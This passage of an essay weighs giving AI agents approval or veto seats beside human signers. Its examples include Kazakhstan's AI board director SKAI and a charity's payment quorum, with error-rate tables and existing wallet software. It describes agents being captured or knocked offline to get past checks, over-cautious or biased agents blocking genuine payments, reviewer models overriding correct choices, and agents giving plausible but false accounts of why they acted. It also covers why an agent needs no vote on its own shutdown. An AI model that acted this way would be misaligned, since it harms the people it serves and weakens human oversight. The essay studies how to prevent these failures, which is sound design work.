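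There is no sign that this happened. BAQ.KZ's Russian-language news report *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) says that in January 2026 the Fund's managing director for digitalisation said SKAI, like the other members, had voted in favour on practically all questions. He said each meeting had three to seven questions, which makes between 18 and 42 votes over six meetings. This record can't show whether SKAI would catch a bad proposal. SKAI also works from 17 years of the board's decisions, so we might expect it to agree with the board.

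SKAI is not obviously independent of the government either, because the government would have several ways to influence its vote. The government is the Fund's sole shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. BAQ.KZ reports that the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, and the computer that runs SKAI belongs to a company in the Fund's portfolio.

### Was the appointment legal?

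Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. The Fund relies on a separate law governing the Fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board's members. Ospanov points out that this settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. The Fund's law contains no eligibility rule of its own, and it applies the ordinary company rules to the Fund unless it provides otherwise.

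The financial regulator took the same view, according to *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. An association of minority shareholders had asked the regulator about the appointment and published the reply. The regulator said that the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal responsibility and a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests.

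Absentee voting may create a further problem. In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings were absentee meetings, in which members vote by ballot. Ospanov asks who signs SKAI's ballot. If a human operator does, a court might decide that SKAI has delegated its vote, which Kazakh law forbids directors from doing. If nobody does, it's unclear whether SKAI counts towards the number of ballots needed for a valid decision.

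A director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision can challenge that decision in court if the board broke the rules. A shareholder can too, but the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

SKAI seems to have stayed on the board after the regulator's reply. Samruk-Kazyna's web page *Board of Directors* still listed it in August 2026. The Fund has since got a new head, as Kemelova (2026) reported on 1 December in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, so its policy on SKAI may change.

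Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires directors to be natural persons. Kazakhstan's rule is much like Delaware's on paper, but its government appointed an AI anyway. Some other jurisdictions let a company serve as a director. Ospanov gives the example of the Astana International Financial Centre, which has its own company law. An AI that ran a company might in principle join a board this way, though a human would probably have to act for the company.

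These rules apply to directors, not to everyone who approves a payment. A board that isn't allowed to include an AI can still authorise software to pay invoices, as many already do. The charity's agent is closer to that software than to SKAI, as long as the directors remain responsible for the arrangement.

### Why a quorum needs signers who can answer for their approvals

If the charity pays a forger, it can question a human signer to help find out how the forgery got through. It can dismiss her, which stops her from doing it again and warns her successor. It can also sue her and might recover some of the money, though few finance directors could repay $600,000. If she was dishonest, the state can prosecute her. The threat of prosecution is particularly useful against collusion, which the quorum does little to stop.

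These measures work poorly on an agent. The charity can ask the agent why it signed, but it may give a plausible story instead of the actual cause. SKAI's first board meeting shows why a board may need good answers. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records that SKAI reported a 75% rise in the Fund's purchases from domestic producers in a year. It also gives the number of contracts as 7,227, up from 414, although the number of producers fell. One of these figures may be a misprint. A human director who presented them could expect to be asked about them, and her reputation would suffer if she had no answer.

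The charity can also replace the agent, which is cheaper than replacing a director. But the threat of replacement won't make an agent more careful if it doesn't care about its own future. Suing the agent is pointless, since it owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person.

Under the charity's 2-of-3 rule, one director always signs, so somebody is answerable for every payment. Her accountability is weaker than it looks, because she can say she relied on the agent, and the other director may never have seen the request. If both directors had to sign, the charity could question two people and compare their answers. Schrock's protocol requires accountable humans for every approval partly for this reason.

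### The operator

The law could fill the gap by treating the agent's signature as the act of whoever operates it. Courts already do something similar. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed by its chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Employers can likewise be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising their workers.

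Making the operator liable protects outsiders better than it protects the charity. If the charity runs the agent itself, it is both operator and victim, so the liability changes nothing. The charity could instead hire a supplier to run the agent, under a contract that makes the supplier cover forged payments. The supplier would then have a reason to test the agent, but it would also charge for the risk or try to cap its liability.

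### A named sponsor

The charity could also name a person who answers for everything the agent signs. This sponsor might be the head of operations or the employee who set up the agent. An auditor would then find a person's name beside every signature, as Kumaresan wants from a chain of signatures.

The objection is that the sponsor may have been unable to foresee or prevent the signature. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that people who make and use AI agents often can't predict an agent's decisions, and can't monitor them all without losing the benefit of delegating. Punishing someone for a harm she could not have prevented deters nobody, and may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

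The objection is convincing when the sponsor is a junior employee who has to accept whatever the agent does, but weaker when she has real control over it. She can't foresee its vote on a particular forged invoice, but she can test the agent on 150 others, check it again after each update and take its key away. Holding her responsible for failing to do those things would be fair and would give her a reason to do them.

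It is also weaker against an organisation. The charity can't predict every signature, but it could have required both directors to sign instead of giving the agent a seat. If the charity has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has to consider that expense when deciding whether to use an agent. Arbel and colleagues are right that liability won't prevent an unforeseeable error, but it can still discourage people from giving a seat to an agent that makes many of them.

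### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on AIs as well as on the humans behind them. They compare relying only on human liability to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's killing spree but never the employee. Sometimes the employer could have prevented the crime, but often only the employee could have.

They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. A managing AI would hold a secure digital certificate and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid certificate as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not avoid responsibility by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority.

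Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to be careful because a successful lawsuit against it would take away money and computing power they need for their own goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and disappear. The argument requires only that AIs behave as if they were pursuing goals, whether or not they are conscious.

If the charity gave its third key to an A-corp, it could sue the A-corp for approving a forgery. Suppose, as before, that one request in 100 is forged, and the A-corp's agent approves 2% of forgeries and 95% of genuine invoices. About one in 4,700 of the invoices it signs would then be forged. If the A-corp had to repay $600,000 whenever the charity paid a forgery it had signed, a fee of about $128 per signature would cover its losses. If the agent were captured and signed everything, the fee would have to be about $6,000. The fee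 would therefore give the charity some idea of how reliable the A-corp's owners thought their agent was.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an A-corp's owners normally lose no more than they have invested. An A-corp with $60,000 could repay only a tenth of the charity's loss, unless a court made its owners pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter liability if experience shows it's needed.

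Liability would also give the agent a stake in every invoice. An A-corp that earned $128 for a signature and risked $600,000 would do best to refuse any invoice with more than about one chance in 4,700 of being forged, even if the refusal cost the charity and the contractor much more. The charity would also have to make the A-corp pay for refusing genuine invoices, and those losses are harder to estimate.

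Liability also wouldn't deter a forger who had captured the agent, since the forger loses nothing when the A-corp pays. Liability would give the A-corp a reason to guard against capture, but only if its AIs respond to incentives as Arbel and colleagues expect, which is uncertain for an agent whose only job is to read invoices. An A-corp still couldn't be a director in Delaware, because directors there must be natural people.

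### What AI companies would have to disclose

The charity mostly risks its own money, but when an AI company lets agents approve the training or release of other AIs, the consequences can fall on people who had no say in it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want governments to set a disclosure standard for these companies.

They propose that each company list the major decisions it will not delegate to AI agents. The list might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of agents, and shutting agents down. Each company would also report how often its human approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals and describe any case in which an AI made a decision reserved for humans.

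The companies say humans still make the most important decisions of this kind, but it is unclear which decisions they will reserve for humans as agents improve. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't yet said which.

Pistillo and colleagues also want independent assessors to check what the companies report, and they doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. The most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026, was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted.

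A list of reserved decisions would be more informative if it also gave the number of approvals required and how many must come from people. A company could describe a decision as "reserved for human authorisation" whether two people must agree or one executive approves whatever an agent recommends. It might even use the phrase for a rule like the charity's 2-of-3. Article 14(5) is clearer because it states how many people must confirm a match and counts only people.

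## Which designs use an AI's judgement without letting it decide?

A charity can require human signatures for every large payment and still use what its agent notices. Suppose the treasurer becomes a third human key holder, and every large payment needs at least two human signatures. After a flood the charity needs tents, and a supplier it has never used offers them for $500,000, payable today. The supplier could be genuine, or a forger could be exploiting the emergency. A member of staff proposes the payment, so the agent isn't judging its own draft.

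### Six designs for one payment

| Design | The payment passes when | Who can block it | If the AI is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | Two humans sign | Any two humans | The humans decide without advice |
| Veto-only seat | Two humans sign and the AI doesn't object in time | The AI, or any two humans | The payment passes without the AI's check |
| AI approval on top of the human quorum | Two humans and the AI sign | The AI, or any two humans | Nothing passes |
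| Two-part quorum | Two of three humans and two of three AIs sign | Any two humans, or any two AIs | If one AI is offline, the other two must both sign |
| Ordinary seat, raised threshold | Any three of the four signers sign | Any two signers | All three humans must sign |
| Ordinary seat for low-risk actions only | Two humans sign, because $500,000 isn't low-risk | Any two humans | No effect on this payment |

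The veto-only seat and the compulsory approval differ only when the AI does not answer. With a veto-only seat, a forger who can take the agent offline avoids its veto. If the agent's approval is compulsory, the same attack stops the charity from paying anyone, including the forger.

The next table uses the same illustrative error rates. Each signer approves 10% of forgeries and 95% of genuine requests, and their errors are independent. The biased AI approves only half of the genuine requests involving new suppliers.

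| Design | Forgeries paid, AI working | Forgeries paid, AI captured | Genuine requests paid, AI working | Genuine requests paid, AI biased | Genuine requests paid, AI offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | 2.8% | 2.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Veto-only seat | 0.28% | 2.8% | 94.3% | 49.6% | 99.3% |
| AI approval on top | 0.28% | 2.8% | 94.3% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Two-part quorum, one AI affected | 0.08% | 0.53% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
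| Two-part quorum, all AIs affected | 0.08% | 2.8% | 98.6% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Raised threshold | 0.37% | 2.8% | 98.6% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| Low-risk actions only | 2.8% | 2.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

In every design, a captured AI that approves everything leaves the charity with the 2.8% error rate of its human quorum, provided the AI's opinion doesn't sway the humans. If its advice raised each human's error rate to 30%, as in the earlier example, about 22% of forgeries would get through in any design where the humans see the advice before deciding.

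Raising the threshold lets through slightly more forgeries than requiring the AI's signature, but it refuses far fewer genuine suppliers, because the three humans can overrule the AI if they all agree. If one request in 100 is forged, adding a compulsory AI signature to the human quorum pays off only when a false refusal costs less than about $2,600, while raising the threshold pays off up to about $18,000. After a flood, going without tents could easily cost more than $18,000.

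The two-part quorum looks best only because the table assumes that the three AIs make different mistakes. If they always erred together, the figures would be the same as for a single compulsory AI signature. Leading models' errors are correlated strongly enough that the real figures probably lie well between these two cases.

An adviser gives no protection against collusion, because two human key holders working with the forger can ignore its advice. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which compares vetoes in nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, concludes that recommendations consistently fail to constrain motivated actors. With a raised threshold, the two conspirators would also need approval from either the agent or the third human.

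An AI that doesn't decide may still give useful advice. AI Treasury Council, a hackathon prototype, has five AI agents debate each spending proposal, cite their sources and vote before any key holder signs. An optional extra agent argues against every proposal. The signers may learn something from its reasons, but not from the fact that it objects, since it always does.

Restricting the AI's seat to low-risk actions requires a definition of low-risk. If the agent could replace one human signature on payments under $500, a forger could try to split the $500,000 into more than a thousand small invoices, so the charity would also need a daily limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and puts all payments in its highest-risk group, alongside deletions and changes to permissions. Actions in this group always need fresh approval from the owner, so an agent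 under that scheme could not approve any payments.

### Counting refusals as well as approvals

In an ordinary k-of-n account, a refusal has no effect once enough others have signed. The rule in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* also counts objections. Several evaluators, mostly programs, examine the same record of a proposed change to a company's cloud systems, and each approves, rejects or abstains. A veto or a set number of rejections stops the change. Otherwise, the change passes if enough evaluators approve. If too few do, the system escalates the decision, for example to a person.

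Suppose a change needs four approvals from seven evaluators, and two rejections block it. With four approvals, one rejection and two abstentions, the change passes. With three approvals, one rejection and three abstentions, it goes to escalation. With five approvals and two rejections, it fails, although a plain 4-of-7 rule would have approved it.

For the tent payment, the charity could set the limit at two rejections and give its agent no veto. The agent then couldn't stop the payment alone, but its rejection would count towards the limit if one of the humans also rejected the payment.

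The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* has seven evaluators. Two check written policy, two check what else depends on the system, one assesses risk, one simulates the change, and one asks a human. Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two of these types, and high-risk changes need four from at least three. For protected systems, the dependency checkers and the human each have a veto.

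The six automated evaluators can supply all four approvals, so the prototype doesn't require any human approval, even for high-risk changes. A human with a veto can still stop a change to a protected system. The charity would need to add a condition that two approvals come from people. The rule allows this, because the organisation can require approvals from particular types of evaluator.

In tests on 10,000 artificial requests, the system blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a simpler policy check let 336 of them through. The researchers had planted known faults and written rules that covered them, so the result mainly shows that the software followed its rules. The published measures also leave out how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests the system held up, which the charity would want to know about a veto. A more useful test found that relying on a single evaluator instead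 of the group decision would have let through 61 of 200 cases where evaluators produced malformed answers.

### A two-part rule with nested quorums

Privy's wallet software could express a two-part rule without special programming, because it allows one quorum to be a member of another. When the inner quorum reaches its threshold, it counts as a single approval in the outer one.

The charity would create two quorums, one of its three human key holders and one of three AI keys, each with a threshold of two. It would then make these the only two members of an outer quorum that requires both to approve. To buy the tents, two humans and two AIs would have to sign.

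The outer threshold is the dangerous setting, because lowering it to one would let two AIs pay the supplier without any human's approval. Privy's quorums can own spending policies as well as wallets, so the charity could give the human group sole control of its policies. It should do the same for the quorum settings if it can.

Nesting also solves a problem with ordinary quorums, where each extra agent reduces the number of humans who must sign unless the threshold rises too. If the outer quorum consisted of the three humans and one group of AIs, with a threshold of three, the group would supply at most one approval however many AIs it contained, so at least two humans would always have to sign.

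Privy allows only one level of nesting, so the charity couldn't divide the human group further by department. Privy's own example is a security team inside a larger group of administrators. The version with humans and AIs applies the same feature, and its security would depend on who controlled the AI keys.

### The cost of a veto

An agent with a veto can do serious harm even if no payment is wrongly approved. If it blocks payment to a genuine supplier, people go without tents. An attacker who controlled the agent could block every payment until the charity paid a ransom, and an over-cautious agent could do nearly as much damage without any attacker.

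Software can fail in the same way. In Safe's accounts, a guard is a program that checks each transaction and can block it. Safe's *Smart Account Reference* warns that a broken guard can stop an account from working, and Safe Foundation adds that a faulty or malicious one can lock up the funds.

Safenet, which Safe Foundation launched in production in October 2026, is a network of outside checkers whose approval an account can require on top of its owners' signatures. If a forger substitutes an address that differs from the usual one by a few characters, the checkers are supposed to notice and withhold their approval. The trial version was down about 0.1% of the time, according to Safe Foundation's *safenet beta q2 progress learnings and what is next* (2026). At that rate, the network would be down for nearly nine hours a year, which hardly matters for most payments but could matter a good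 deal during a flood.

One way to limit the downside is to let the AI block a payment only when it can point to a fault that software can confirm. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a similar restriction on AI reviewers. Each task began with one of seven options already chosen, and the reviewer could recommend another. The aim was to meet a fixed requirement, such as a budget, and then do as well as possible on a further goal. Under a broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, but under a narrow rule it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the requirement and that the replacement met it.

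The reviewers were two fairly small open models, from the Qwen and Mistral families. In a task about choosing policies, each reviewer saw 96 choices that were already the best available. Under the broad rule, each replaced 85 of these with something worse. The narrow rule prevented all these mistakes. When the original choice had broken the requirement, the narrow rule led to the best choice just as often as the broad rule did.

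In a second task, about selecting public projects, the narrow rule prevented many improvements to choices that were permissible but not the best. As a result, the share of best choices in such cases fell by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

Telling the reviewer that it could leave a choice alone wasn't a reliable alternative. Given that option, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, but it also kept 19 of 48 choices that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices. Both models could also escalate, but neither ever did.

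Ali's reviewers replaced decisions instead of blocking them, so the figures don't carry over to a veto, though the idea does. The agent could block the tent payment if the supplier's registration number didn't exist or the bank account was in another company's name, but could only advise the humans about vaguer suspicions. A bias against new suppliers would then do much less harm. But a careful forger leaves no fault that software can confirm.

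Another way to limit the damage is to fall back on stricter rules instead of stopping everything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that enforce agreed rules on AI development. If every major country had to approve each new set of rules, any one of them could halt the industry by refusing. The paper considers accepting this, on the ground that AI development should have the consent of everyone it could seriously affect. It also suggests that the chips could revert to a more restrictive baseline when a set of rules expires, though this would be difficult with early versions of the technology. The charity's baseline could be to pay its staff and existing suppliers their usual amounts whenever the agent is unavailable, which would keep the charity running but wouldn't cover buying the tents.

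### How hard should an override be?

The humans need some way to overrule a mistaken veto. But if the two people who signed the payment can cancel the veto with one click, it becomes little more than a warning. If they cancel every veto, the charity pays 2.8% of forgeries, as it would without the AI. If they cancel half, it pays about 1.5%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some reason to expect frequent overrides. In the study, people wrote rules in advance for an AI agent, but 114 of the 140 rules left the decision until the agent asked. The agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. An override works the same way, except that the person asked has already decided to pay.

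The charity could instead require all three humans to agree before they overrule the agent. The rate of false approvals is then 0.37%, the same as with the raised threshold, because both designs pass a payment if two humans and the AI approve it or if all three humans do. A 3-of-4 quorum is therefore equivalent to a compulsory AI check that the humans can override only unanimously.

A delay can also let the owners override an AI. Safe Research's *Fiducia* (2025) describes a guard with an automated co-signer, which could use AI. Payments that the owners have listed in advance as trusted go through as soon as the owners sign. A payment to a new address goes through at once only if the co-signer also approves it. If the co-signer refuses or is offline, the owners can still make the payment after a delay, 24 hours in the example.

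So the co-signer can delay the charity's payment by a day but can't block it permanently. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to ring the supplier on a number from an independent source. Even a day may be too long when tents are needed urgently, and a forger has every reason to claim urgency.

*Safer Safes*, a specification from Optimism, the group behind a payment network built on Ethereum, handles repeated blocking well. The system is in production, though it is not specific to AI. The owners first schedule a transaction, and during the delay one owner can cancel it. Each cancellation raises the number of owners needed for the next one by one, up to a cap. The cap is either the approval threshold or the number of owners who could block a transaction anyway by refusing to approve it, whichever is smaller. The number needed to cancel returns to one when a transaction goes through.

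In the charity's 3-of-4 quorum, the cap would be two. If the agent cancelled the tent payment on its own, the humans could schedule a new one, and the agent would need a human's help to cancel that. A captured agent could therefore delay every payment once, but it couldn't block any indefinitely.

In an emergency, the charity might want to require fewer approvals. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* allows this through a "break-glass" rule. The number of approvals can change, but the system still limits permission to the specific action, keeps a full record and requires a review afterwards. In the prototype, emergency permissions typically lasted two minutes. The charity could let two humans buy the tents without the agent's approval and require the third human to review the payment the next morning. The review would help the charity learn from a fraud, but it wouldn't recover the money.

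Any override needs a log of what the agent objected to, who overruled it, why, and how the payment turned out. The log doesn't stop a payment by itself, but it can show whether the agent's vetoes are justified. If the humans overruled 20 vetoes in a year and all 20 suppliers were genuine, the agent is probably too strict. The design in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* keeps each evaluator's answer as well as the total, so a reviewer can tell a contested approval from a unanimous one.

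Tests of overrides usually examine whether the mechanism works rather than how well people use it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a human-approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the experiment generated the approvals at random, so it did not test how well people would decide.

### What people have built

Most of these designs exist in some form, although their automated checks don't necessarily use a language model. Safe's help pages, for example, describe a guard called Hypernative Guardian that passes low-risk transactions, flags suspicious ones and blocks high-risk ones according to policies the owners set.

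A separate project, *Guardian*, splits a wallet's key among an AI agent, a program that checks policy and a human. Any two can sign, and the actions allowed depend on which two do. The agent and the policy program can presumably handle routine payments without the human, so the design is close to giving the agent a seat for low-risk actions. The existing implementation takes about 1.1 seconds to produce a signature.

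| Design | Closest example | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | AI Treasury Council | Hackathon prototype |
| Veto-only seat | Hypernative Guardian | Available to Safe's users |
| AI approval on top | Safenet | In production, with outside checkers instead of one AI |
| Two-part quorum | Privy's nested quorums | Available feature; the human-and-AI version is only an idea |
| Raised threshold | Any k-of-n account | Standard software |
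| Low-risk actions only | GitHub's Copilot approvals, *Guardian* | Public preview, for code; working prototype, for payments |

These examples show that software can enforce the rules, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI holding a key would catch a forged invoice.

### Rules for any AI seat

Whichever design the charity chooses, its agent's seat should come with some restrictions.

| Rule | Reason | What exists |
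|---|---|---|
| No approval of its own proposals | Its signature would add no check | In Schrock's draft; Safe's guide does the opposite |
| No vote on its powers, retraining or shutdown | It has a stake in the outcome | Possible with separate quorums |
| No vote on its removal | A faulty agent could keep its seat | Possible with separate quorums |
| A key that expires and that humans can revoke | People forget old permissions, and capture needs a fast response | Expiry and revocation both exist, but not always together |
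| Fresh tests after a model change | Good results for one version may not hold for the next | Aylward's draft proposes reviews of updates |
| Sealed votes until everyone has voted | The agent's verdict would influence the humans | Proposed for this purpose, with little sign of use |

If the charity's 3-of-4 quorum also controls the list of key holders, removing an agent that won't sign takes all three humans, so a faulty agent could stay in place while one of them is on holiday. A guard can cause a worse problem because it can block the transaction the owners use to remove it. Safe Research's guard avoids this by letting the owners schedule its removal and complete it after a delay.

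By contrast, Newton's *Safe guard*, a demonstration by a software vendor, blocks every ordinary transaction by the owners, including one to remove the guard. This protects the money if the owners are deceived, but it leaves them dependent on the guard's designers. The charity would do better to let any two of its three humans remove the agent, without giving the agent a vote.

If the agent's approval counts towards a threshold, it seems safe to let any one human suspend its key at once, because payments then need more human signatures. If the agent holds a veto, suspending it should take two humans and a delay, because this removes a safeguard and a dishonest director could otherwise do it just before submitting a forged invoice.

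Keys need both an expiry date and a means of revocation. Bucci and colleagues point out that permission should end when the reason for it ends, and that an expiry date merely limits the damage if nobody notices that the reason has ended. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes records of human permission that expire after 24 hours by default. Software can check these records offline because there is no central list of cancellations, but a captured agent might be able to keep using one until it expires. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

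Revoking a key doesn't necessarily cancel what it has already signed. The account should therefore check at the moment of payment whether the key is still valid, in case the agent signed for the tents at four o'clock and the humans revoked its key at five. Bucci and colleagues accept that revocation and payment will sometimes race. Optimism warns that if the owners remove its delay system, transactions they had cancelled may become executable again, because the old signatures are still valid. Its remedy is to move the account's transaction counter past those transactions.

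The charity could enforce retesting by tying the agent's key to one version of the model, so that the key lapses when the version changes. The humans would issue a new key after the agent had again passed the test on 150 forgeries. Since a provider can change a model without changing its name, the key should also expire every month or so.

To seal a vote cryptographically, each member submits a short code computed from their vote and a secret random number. When all the codes are in, the members reveal their votes and numbers, and anyone can check them against the codes. Members therefore can't see each other's votes before submitting their own code, or change their vote afterwards. They should sign the payment only after the votes are revealed, because the signatures can be used as soon as somebody has collected enough of them. One absent member could hold up the vote, so the charity would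 have to set a deadline, perhaps an hour for the tents, and count silence as a refusal.
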